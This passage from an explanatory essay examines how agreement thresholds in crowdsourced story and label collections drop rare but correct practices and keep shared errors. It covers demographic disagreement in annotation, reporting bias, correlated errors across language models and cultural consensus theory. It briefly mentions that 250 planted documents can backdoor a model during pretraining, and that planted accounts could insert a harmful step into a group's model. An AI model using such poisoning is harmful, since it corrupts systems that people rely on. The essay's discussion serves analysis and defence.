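The correct events that fall below the threshold are mostly ones that few storytellers had a reason to write down, because few people do them, few situations call for them, or few people know about them. A common event such as ordering food survives at almost any threshold.

### Small communities, rare situations and scarce knowledge

Across much of South Asia, people customarily eat with the right hand, but hardly anyone would mention this in a collection of restaurant stories by American writers. A custom that hundreds of millions of people follow can appear in as few accounts as a mistake does if few of the accounts come from the community that follows it.

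An action can also be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare. Nearly everyone would agree that if a diner chokes, somebody should help and somebody should call an ambulance, but people describing a typical meal don't include choking. Dev's allergy warning is rare for the same reason, and so is buying the weak drugs in Pharmacy World.

Few people may know the better action even when the situation is familiar. Most people asked to describe a heart attack would probably describe a patient clutching his chest. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) note that the recognised symptoms, such as crushing chest pain that spreads down the left arm, historically come from White male patients. Women and Black patients often have different or subtler symptoms. A cardiac nurse might therefore write that she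 asks about milder symptoms before ruling out a heart attack. If she is the only nurse among 60 writers, the filter drops her precaution.

| Example | Why it is rare | Accounts that could show it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eating with the right hand | few writers belong to the community | those by members of the community |
| Helping a choking diner | few meals include choking | those in which somebody chokes |
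| Asking about subtler symptoms | few writers know to ask | those by people who treat heart attacks |

In all three examples, the action may have high support among the accounts in the last column, but the filter calculates support across all accounts. If six of 600 restaurant stories include a choking diner, and somebody helps in all six, then helping has 100% support among those six stories but 1% support overall.

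### Why more stories can make exclusion surer

Suppose 8% of writers belong to a community, 75% of them mention one of its practices, and nobody else does. The practice's expected support is

0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06

or 6% of all accounts. A share threshold of 1 in 15 requires 6.7%. The table below applies the binomial formula to this community and to a slightly larger one, which makes up 10% of writers and so gives its practice an expected support of 7.5%.

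| Accounts | Accounts needed at 1 in 15 | Community of 8%: practice dropped | Community of 10%: practice dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 51% | 33% |
| 600 | 40 | 73% | 20% |
| 6,000 | 400 | 98% | about 1% |

(As before, these are calculations that assume independent writers and perfect grouping.)

With 60 accounts, chance largely determines whether the smaller community's practice survives. Its share varies between collections with a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points, and its expected share is only 0.7 points below the threshold. With 6,000 accounts, the standard deviation is only about 0.3 points, so the observed share stays close to 6%, which is below the threshold.

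Collecting more stories makes the filter more consistent, which helps a community whose share of the writers is just above the cutoff and hurts one just below it. If 75% of a community's members mention a practice, the cutoff is 8.9% of the writers. A community that supplies less than 6.7% of the writers can't expect to reach the threshold even if every member mentions the practice.

A fixed count threshold of four has the opposite effect. As the number of accounts grows, the expected number of mentions from the smaller community rises from 3.6 to 36 to 360. The practice misses the threshold about half the time with 60 accounts, 7% of the time with 120, and almost never with 600, but at 600 most 1% slips also pass.

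A share threshold can exclude the practices of communities that together make up most of a collection. If twelve communities each supply 8% of the writers in a collection of 6,000 accounts, each community's own practice has a 98% chance of being dropped, even though together they supply 96% of the writers. The surviving model would describe only what the communities have in common, and it might not describe any of them very well.

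### Do majority votes remove group differences?

Researchers have mostly studied how minority views are lost in labels rather than in stories. Several annotators judge whether a text is hateful or sad, for example, and the dataset keeps only the majority's answer.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined whom the majority answer represents. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority's on eight tasks from three datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the task of spotting disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. Some of them may have been careless, so the researchers also compared social groups on a sentiment task. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, while differences by gender and political affiliation were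 not statistically significant.

The racial gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. (The degrees of freedom in the reported test imply 2,390 observations, but the dataset has 1,481 annotators. If some people entered the test more than once, the evidence for the gap is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.03 suggests.)

The same three researchers then tried to preserve the disagreement in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) by training a model with a separate output for each of the 18 annotators of 27,665 social media posts. They combined the outputs by vote only at the end. This model predicted the majority's hate speech label slightly better than one trained on majority labels, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Reducing the annotations to majority labels had apparently discarded information that was useful even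 for predicting the majority. Results on six emotion tasks were mixed.

A later test in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) was less encouraging. It used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. A model trained on majority labels was 80% accurate on unanimous test posts and 58% accurate on disputed ones. A model with separate outputs for annotators was only 54.5% accurate on the disputed posts, and only about 31% of its predictions on them matched a dissenting annotator. However, this model averaged its outputs before making each prediction, which may have erased minority views it had learned.

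HateXplain also gives some evidence that some of the disagreements came from different standards rather than careless mistakes. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and when they split between "hateful" and "offensive", they often highlighted much the same words, which suggests that they had read the post the same way. But the dataset doesn't record who the annotators were, so we can't tell whether their standards differed by community.

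Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Whose View of Safety?*, to answer that question. They recruited 637 people, in 30 groups of similar size defined by gender, age range and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 prompts and the images generated from them. Each prompt-image pair received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

| Comparison | Chance that the first gives the higher harm score |
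|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 |

A value of 0.5 would mean no difference, so these gaps are small, and the one for age is negligible. They shrank further when people judged how harmful others would find the image. But narrower groups were sometimes more distinctive. On a scale that corrects for chance, Black raters of all ages agreed with each other 12% more than with outsiders, and for Black members of Generation Z the figure was 39%. Comparing broad groups can therefore miss a community whose members largely agree.

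Results also conflict over DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people of different backgrounds rated for safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics predicted DICES ratings only weakly, though they predicted toxicity ratings well. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, learned simple rules that reproduced each group's majority judgments in DICES. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. In one comparison, millennials objected when a chatbot kindly changed the subject after a user claimed that the Earth was flat, while older raters were more likely to accept the chatbot's response.

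Both results can be true if groups agree about most conversations and differ over a few. Small groups will also differ from the majority by chance, so it would help to compare them with random groups of the same size. Oesterling and colleagues did separate some plain errors from differences in values, such as annotators rating the whole conversation when asked to rate only the chatbot's last response.

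*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The differences measured above support the weaker claim that groups sometimes disagree systematically and that a vote then hides the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that group identity doesn't uniformly predict what an individual will think.

Labels are only a partial guide to stories, because every annotator answers the question, while a storyteller can follow a custom without mentioning it. A majority vote is also much stricter than the thresholds in most story systems. If one of three annotators dissents, the dissenting label has 33% support, five times what a threshold of 1 in 15 requires. The label studies show that some disagreement is systematic, but they don't measure how much a story filter would lose.

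### Customs within one country

In *Common to Whom?*, a closer match from India, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people, five from each of five regions, 611 questions about everyday life. People answered in their own words, as storytellers do. An answer counted as recognised in a region if at least four of the five people there agreed on it.

All five regions had a recognised answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same everywhere for only 52 of them (39.4%). Traffic customs were the most uniform, while food and festivals varied most. The harvest festival game, for example, was kite flying in central India and jallikattu, or bull-taming, in the south.

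Their question about the most common gift for new parents had different recognised answers across India: jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery with sweets in the centre. No answer could pass a filter that pooled all 25 people and still required four-fifths to agree, so India would appear to have no usual gift.

A threshold of 1 in 15 would keep all of these answers, because each region supplies a fifth of the people and everyone had to name a gift. A custom is less likely to pass the threshold in stories, because people who follow it may not mention it. If a region supplies a fifth of the writers, 80% of them follow a custom, and 40% of those mention it, the custom's expected support is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 6.4%, which is just below 1 in 15 (about 6.7%).

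The study probably overstates the differences somewhat. For example, Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Five people are also a small sample. If 60% of a region follows a custom, four or more of the five will name it only about a third of the time.

Other collections of social norms also filter by agreement, which can make consensus look stronger than it is. *ScopeBench* (2026) has three people check each norm and keeps those on which at least two agree with the proposed label. It reports that 97.44% of the 3,323 remaining norms are unanimous, but this figure doesn't measure how many contested norms the rule removed. *VideoNorms* (2025) also keeps only norms with high agreement in its benchmark, but its creators plan to release the full set of annotations, which would let others examine what the filter dropped.

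### Filtered training text

Companies that train language models filter text on a much larger scale. Few of their filters count agreement, but some have a similar effect. One common method keeps text that a reference model predicts well, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this favours the kind of language the reference model was trained on. The filter then tends to remove text in minority dialects.

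In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of White Americans. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak.

They also compared two versions of C4, a large web collection, with and without a filter that deletes pages containing any word on a block list. The filtered version has about 8% fewer documents, but 37% fewer that a classifier identifies as African American Language. The gap is large, although the classifier makes many mistakes, and human readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

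Deas and colleagues report that the block list removed many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyping, which is some of what its designers wanted. But the three readers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyping, so even the harm that the filter prevents is partly disputed.

### Is the loss worth accepting?

A designer may reasonably accept the loss of rare but correct actions. A robot that collects prescriptions needs only one routine that works, and the most common one will usually do. It can pay by card without knowing every other way to pay, and nobody is harmed if it never chats to the pharmacist. The judges of the generated bank-robbery stories also seemed to find little missing.

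Weighting errors by the harm they do can strengthen this case. The earlier example had 60 accounts, with 100 possible slips at a rate of 1% each and 20 rare but true events at 5% each. Suppose each slip the filter keeps does 100 units of harm, and each true event it drops does 1 unit. In the second column of results, one of the 20 events is a precaution whose loss does 1,000 units of harm.

| Threshold | Expected harm if all 20 events are harmless variants | Expected harm if one is a vital precaution |
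|---|---|---|
| 3 | 233 | 650 |
| 4 | 44 | 691 |
| 5 | 20 | 839 |
| 6 | 19 | 939 |

If all the rare events are harmless variants, a strict threshold of six is best, even though it drops more than 90% of them. If they include a single vital precaution, the best threshold falls to three, and the filter still loses the precaution 42% of the time. The units are invented, but the example shows that the case for a strict threshold depends on weighing harmful errors against harmless omissions. Nobody can confirm that the omissions are harmless without looking at what the filter removed.

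An omission can cause a harmful action, as with the theft in Pharmacy World. Quixote also penalizes unlisted actions, which discourages an agent from taking precautions that the filter dropped. Accepting the loss is safer if the agent stops and asks a person when its routine fails. This wouldn't help with Dev's allergy, because the order still goes through, so the routine doesn't fail.

For warnings, keeping rare content can be the more cautious choice. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group has a rule against it. This would produce some unnecessary warnings, and too many would make the system useless. But when a false alarm wastes only a moment and a missed danger could kill someone, one credible account may be enough to justify a check.

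The benefit of filtering also varies. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines a pipeline that keeps only 2.1% of the original web text, and concludes from experiments that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If so, developers may be giving up minority dialects for a fairly small gain. Pretraining is not as resilient to planted text, since 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor. Quixote has no comparable resilience because it rewards whatever events the filter keeps.

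The argument for one common routine is weakest when a system uses the routine to judge other people. A robot waiter that never says a blessing does Chloe no harm, but if a restaurant's security software learned normal behaviour from the same stories, it might flag her for saying one.

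## Why do errors that many people share pass through?

An agreement threshold removes content only for being rare, such as a blessing that one person mentions, so it keeps mistakes that many people make. Suppose 60 people describe how to treat a nosebleed, and 30% of them have the patient tilt his head back. The usual advice is to lean forward, so that the blood doesn't run down the throat. About 18 accounts will contain the mistake, so a threshold of four accounts will almost certainly keep it. A threshold above 30% would remove it, along with every correct step that fewer than 30% of writers mention.

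People share errors when they hold the same misconception, learned about an activity from the same fiction, copy from the same source, or leave out the same things. Shared omissions are the easiest to miss because the accounts contain nothing to count.

### Misconceptions and films

The nosebleed writers could have made the same error without copying from one another. The filter relies on errors being rarer than true events, so it fails when a misconception is popular. If more than half of the writers hold the misconception, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding more writers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

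Text on the web contains popular errors too. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes KNEXT, a program that collects general claims from large amounts of text. It extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. Some of the 126 may come from fantasy, or from the program misreading sentences that deny the claim. Any count threshold up to 126 would keep both claims. Comparing the two counts gives the right answer here, but an agreement filter only checks whether each claim has enough support by itself.

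Fiction can give many people the same wrong picture of an activity. Few of the people who described John's bank robbery for Li and colleagues had probably seen a real one, and most presumably knew robberies from films. If films show more shouting and guns than real robberies involve, the accounts will too, and shouting will gain support just as ordering food does in the restaurant accounts. Accounts of meals and trips to the pharmacy should contain fewer of these errors, since people have done both themselves.

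A film-style robbery may be exactly what a game player wants, but it would be a poor basis for training bank staff. The 360 people who repaired the robbery stories couldn't have caught the problem either, because they had presumably watched the same films. Their edits show how well the stories fit the popular idea of a robbery. Checking that idea against real robberies would have required asking people who had been through one, such as bank tellers.

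### What everybody leaves out

Riedl (2016) argues in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people tell stories about what was unusual and leave out what they expect others to know. For example, a news report of a bank robbery covers whatever made that robbery newsworthy. A program that reads many such reports may therefore never learn what most robberies have in common.

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. To show this gap, they counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

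| Phrases compared | Mentions | What we know about the world |
|---|---|---|
| somebody's eyes / spleen | 18.5 million / 47,000 | nearly everyone has both |
| "murdered" / "breathed" | 2.8 million / 725,000 | everyone breathes all the time |
| "inhaled" / "exhaled" | 985,000 / 169,000 | people do both equally often |
| "won the race" / "lost the race" | 66,000 / 10,400 | most races have at least as many losers as winners |
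| plane crash / motorcycle crash | 604,000 / 269,000 | 83 and 101,474 crashes in the US in 2006 |

Dividing the mentions by the crashes gives about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. (This is only a rough comparison, because the text also covers other years and countries.)

KNEXT's output was just as skewed. The claim that a person may have eyes appeared about 600 times as often as the claim that a person may have a spleen. With 1,568 mentions, the spleen would still pass any small count threshold, but it would fail a share threshold of even 1% of the mentions that eyes receive.

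Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary but no more. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. People also favour what interests them, so they report a murder but not a scratch on somebody's arm, even though scratches on that exact spot may be uncommon too. And some knowledge is so basic that hardly anyone writes it down, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

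Omissions can lead a program to a false conclusion even if everything it has learned is true. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it contained from earlier times were famous.

Riedl's partial answer is crowdsourcing. A researcher who pays people for typical accounts can ask for ordinary events and choose the level of detail. This removes the pressure on writers to be interesting, and the 60 robbery accounts do describe a fairly ordinary robbery.

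People who write typical accounts write for readers who know what a bank is, which may be why so few of them mentioned John opening the door. A threshold is as likely to drop a step that every diner performs but only 2% of writers mention as it is to drop a slip that 2% of writers make. If nobody mentions the step, even a threshold of one can't recover it.

Unusual accounts sometimes reveal what typical ones leave out. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Gordon and Van Durme suggest collecting common knowledge from sentences like these. In a restaurant collection, "the waiter forgot to bring us menus" is good evidence that waiters normally bring menus. An agreement filter would discard that sentence, and the evidence it provides, because only one person wrote it.

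The technique has limits. Gordon and Van Durme found that even when writers mention a plane only to identify it, they write about "the plane that crashed" much more often than "the plane that landed". They also suggest having people rate how common the extracted events are, but this doesn't help with events that nobody has written about, because those are never extracted. Language models learn from text with the same gaps, so asking a model for typical accounts may not fill them.

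### Counting authors as well as stories

Copying raises support without adding evidence, even when nobody means to deceive the system. Song lyrics appear on many websites, so a program that counts every page will count many sources supporting any claim in the lyrics. KNEXT extracted the claim that lies may be true from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct references, which would help with exact repeats but not with paraphrases.

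They also describe an evaluation of 480 of KNEXT's claims. People judged claims that the program had found at least twice to be more acceptable than claims it had found once, but mentions beyond the second made little difference to the ratings. Copying could explain this, and so could reporting bias, since the most frequent claims are often about what people like to discuss. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that a claim with 50 mentions is much more reliable than one with five.

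An author who writes many accounts also repeats things. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The researchers approved 49,255 stories from 932 workers. The average worker wrote about 53, but one wrote 3,057. The researchers encouraged workers to write many stories by paying bonuses to the top workers and asking them for new stories every day, a sensible way to get good stories.

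One worker's habit could distort an agreement filter that counts stories. If the most prolific worker mentioned the weather in every story, that alone would give the weather a support of 6.2% of stories, close to the 6.7% that a threshold of 1 in 15 requires. Counted by author, its support would be one in 932, or about 0.1%.

The damage can be large even without a single dominant habit. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each worker's stories are all copies of one another. An average over the collection would then be no more reliable than an average over about 208 people who each contributed equally, and less reliable still if the other 931 workers also wrote very different numbers of stories:

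(total stories)² / (sum of each author's stories²) ≤ 49,255² / (3,057² + 931 × 49.6²) ≈ 208

Real workers vary their stories, so the true figure would be higher. A designer can avoid the problem by recording both how many stories contain each event and how many people wrote those stories, then applying the threshold to the number of people. An event in 15 stories by one author would then have less support than an event in four stories by four authors. Counting people doesn't help if the four authors all learned the event from the same film.

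### How many independent accounts are there?

Survey statisticians use a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. For *n* accounts, it is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two writers' errors. It is 0 if one writer's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always make the same errors.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each account's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v* / *n*. A correlation of *r* between every pair of errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*. The effective number is the number of independent accounts whose average would have the same variance.

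With 60 accounts and a correlation (*r*) of 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent accounts is 60 / 6.9, or about 8.7. Adding more accounts never raises this number above 1 / *r*, which is 10 here.

| Correlation | 60 accounts | 600 accounts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 600 | none |
| 0.01 | 38 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The formula assumes that every pair of accounts has the same correlation and that every account is equally prone to error, but neither is quite true of stories. Two accounts by one author are more alike than two by strangers, and people may make slips of wording almost independently yet hold highly correlated beliefs about robberies.

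The effective sample size of 8.7 also describes the uncertainty of an average, whereas a filter checks whether a count reaches a threshold. A designer therefore can't replace 60 with 8.7 in the binomial formula. One alternative is to let the rate of a slip differ between activities. Suppose 1% of writers make the slip on average, but the rate varies enough between activities to produce a correlation of 0.1 between people who describe the same activity.

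| Accounts and threshold | Slip survives, independent writers | Slip survives, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 accounts, threshold of 4 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 600 accounts, threshold of 40 | almost never | 4.5% |

(The last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for counts whose underlying rate varies.)

So with 60 accounts, a modest correlation makes the slip about 18 times as likely to pass. Collecting ten times as many accounts hardly helps, because when the slip passes, it is usually in an activity where it really is common.

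A high effective number of accounts isn't enough to make the filter safe. If 30% of people reliably tilt their heads back for a nosebleed, 600 writers can each have an independent 30% chance of including that mistake. They will count as 600 accounts, but together they will only give a precise estimate of how common the mistake is.

### When a language model writes the accounts

Different people's accounts can also come from a single source if the people use the same language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier summarisation task on Mechanical Turk. Using workers' keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the figure might not apply to tasks that suit language models less well. Georgia Tech collected its accounts in 2012, before such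 tools existed, but a researcher who repeated the work today couldn't assume that people had written the stories.

Suppose 24 of 60 accounts come from one model, and the model makes a particular mistake in a fifth of its stories. The mistake will reach a threshold of four accounts about 74% of the time, even if no human makes it. The model can also crowd out rare events. If 5% of people mention a true event and the model never does, the filter will drop the event about 90% of the time, compared with 65% if people had written all 60 accounts.

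In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
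|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them for similar reasons. An agreement filter would still let these shared errors through, because it counts matching answers regardless of why they match.

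On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about one question in seven, the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

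Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors over 1,000 items was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

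The vote of all nine models was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

On questions of this kind, a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong, and the models may share a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction. But on a separate test whose items had fixed correct answers, nine models still provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

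For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people and estimated that they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. He drew each label from the pooled human answers, so the estimate doesn't account for individual annotators' habits across items. It suggests that people are more independent than models.

### Do models also tell the same stories?

Choosing the same wrong answer is different from writing the same story. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to writing stories, asking 25 models for 50 responses each to 100 open-ended requests. It measured how similar the responses were with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses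 to unrelated requests. Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So models seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

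Neither study measured how varied human answers would be. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so a model that repeats it may only be copying people's habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and recorded what each of the 750 responses compared time to. They found 37 different comparisons, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. A filter that required a comparison to appear in at least 1 in 15 responses, or 50 in total, would keep only the river, the sculptor, the pickpocket and the weaver. It would remove the other 33, including fire, which appeared in 45 responses.

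### Does variety help?

A designer who wants more independent accounts can vary the prompt, the persona or the model. Changing the prompt for a whole panel at once did little in Kohli's tests:

| Panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|
| Nine models, original prompt | 2.18 |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 2.15 |
| More random sampling | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 |
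| Best model from each of seven families | 1.93 |

But every model in a panel received the same version of the prompt, so this doesn't test whether a mixture of prompts would help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested a mixture and found that 12 prompts, each for a different kind of flaw, gave more accurate and more consistent judgments of proofs than the best single prompt repeated 12 times. Putting all 12 instructions into one prompt was no better than using an ordinary prompt. For stories, the equivalent might be to ask one writer about payment, another about safety and a third about things that go wrong.

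Asking models for originality may change less than it appears to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid obvious metaphors, the embeddings spread out considerably and the most common idea became less common. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance.

Personas are a popular way to imitate a varied crowd. Usually, a model is given a person's age, sex and other attributes and asked to answer as that person would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each matched to a real person in a European survey. The synthetic answers varied along only about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real people's answers.

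Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether synthetic respondents covered the full range of real ones. For each real person in two American surveys, they measured the distance to the most similar synthetic person. They took the distance that 95% of people fell within and divided it by the same figure for real people compared with each other. A ratio of 1 would mean that the synthetic group covered real people as well as another human sample would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. In the main tests, all six did worse than a simple program that picked each answer separately, at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it, though the program had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the same people. Some models produced respondents who stayed close to typical real ones. If stories behave like survey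 answers, minority practices may be underrepresented in them too.

Studies disagree on whether combining model families helps. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tested models as substitutes for human annotators, found that combining families consistently reduced error, especially among large models, but more random sampling didn't reliably help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from using different families as judges. Training the same base model a second time with a different random seed added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges.

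*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results. A checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's had the largest gain, 10 percentage points, and the one whose errors overlapped most had the smallest, 3 points. The useful difference came from pairing a cautious model with a decisive one. The study covers only six arrangements and two judges, but if the pattern holds, a designer should compare models' errors on activities whose correct steps are known and choose models that fail on different activities.

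## Can rare content be kept without letting errors back in?

A filter needs more information than the overall count to tell a rare but correct action from a rare mistake. Several methods supply it, and applying them all to the same event makes them easier to compare.

In a variant of the earlier heart-attack example, 60 people describe how they would help the patient, and four of them are cardiac nurses. Three of the nurses ask about milder symptoms before ruling out a heart attack, and nobody else mentions doing this. Only three of the 60 accounts include the check, so a threshold of four removes it. Lowering the threshold to three would keep it, but in the earlier example with 100 possible slips, that change raised the expected number of surviving errors from 0.3 to 2.2.

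| Method | Extra information it needs | Result for the symptom check |
|---|---|---|
| Count within groups | who the writers are, or which situation they describe | kept, with 3 of 4 nurses |
| Weight writers by reliability | many answers from each writer | usually dropped |
| Discount copies | many answers from each writer | support may fall to about 1.2 |
| Surprisingly popular rule | each writer's guess about the others | kept if the guesses are good |
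| Keep the support figure | none | kept, marked "3 in 60" |
| Human review | time from a qualified reviewer | kept if the reviewer approves |

### Counting within communities and situations

If the researchers ask writers what they do for a living, they can count the nurses separately. A rule that requires agreement from half of a group would then keep the symptom check. The researchers can also group accounts by situation. If only three of the 60 stories have a patient without chest pain, and the helper asks about milder symptoms in all three, the support is 3 in 3. Grouping by situation needs no personal information, but somebody has to decide which situations to separate.

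Four nurses are weak evidence, though. When three of four mention something, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such nurses who would mention it is 19% to 99%.

Counting within many small groups also gives slips more chances to pass. Suppose there are 100 possible slips at 1% each. If we divide the 60 writers into 15 groups of four and keep an event for a group when two of its members mention it, about 0.9 slips would pass, three times as many as with a threshold of four for the whole collection. But each would affect only one group's model.

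An attacker, meanwhile, needs only enough planted accounts to sway the group. Under the half-of-the-group rule, four planted accounts could add a harmful step to the nurses' model, even if there were thousands of other writers. Three planted accounts that leave out the symptom check would reduce its support to 3 in 7 and remove it. So the researchers would have to verify that people who say they are nurses really are.

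### Do the writers share one culture?

Researchers don't always know in advance which groups matter. Cultural consensus theory uses people's answers to test whether they all draw on the same body of knowledge. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropological fieldwork in which the researcher knows neither the correct answers nor which informants to trust.

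The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed competence *D*, the probability of knowing an answer instead of guessing it. If each question has *L* possible answers, two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ give the same answer with probability

P(match) = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / *L*

The observed share of matches, *M*, therefore gives an estimate of the product of the two competences:

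*D*₁*D*₂ = (*L* · *M* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

If two students matched on 34 of 40 true-false questions, the product of their competences is 0.70. Working out each person's competence takes at least three people. If the products for the three pairs are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so a program finds the best fit and then gives more weight to the more competent people. If somebody with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and somebody with 0.2 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is about 86%.

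Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions to which the researchers knew the answers. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the method got 39 questions right. It missed one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, who most of the students wrongly believed was named Burton. The method weights people by agreement, so it can't catch an error that most of them share.

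The test for a single culture uses factor analysis, which looks for the patterns behind people's agreement. If everyone draws on one set of answers, the first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it. Informants in Guatemala classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing a hot or a cold remedy. The two classifications show how results differ between people who share one set of answers and people who don't.

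| Question | First factor | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it contagious? | 69% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Does it need a hot or a cold remedy? | 23% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

(The figures are shares of the variation in agreement.)

The first question passes but the second fails, and 11 of the 23 informants who answered the second had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues then checked whether the other 12 formed a culture of their own, but that group also failed. The researchers concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

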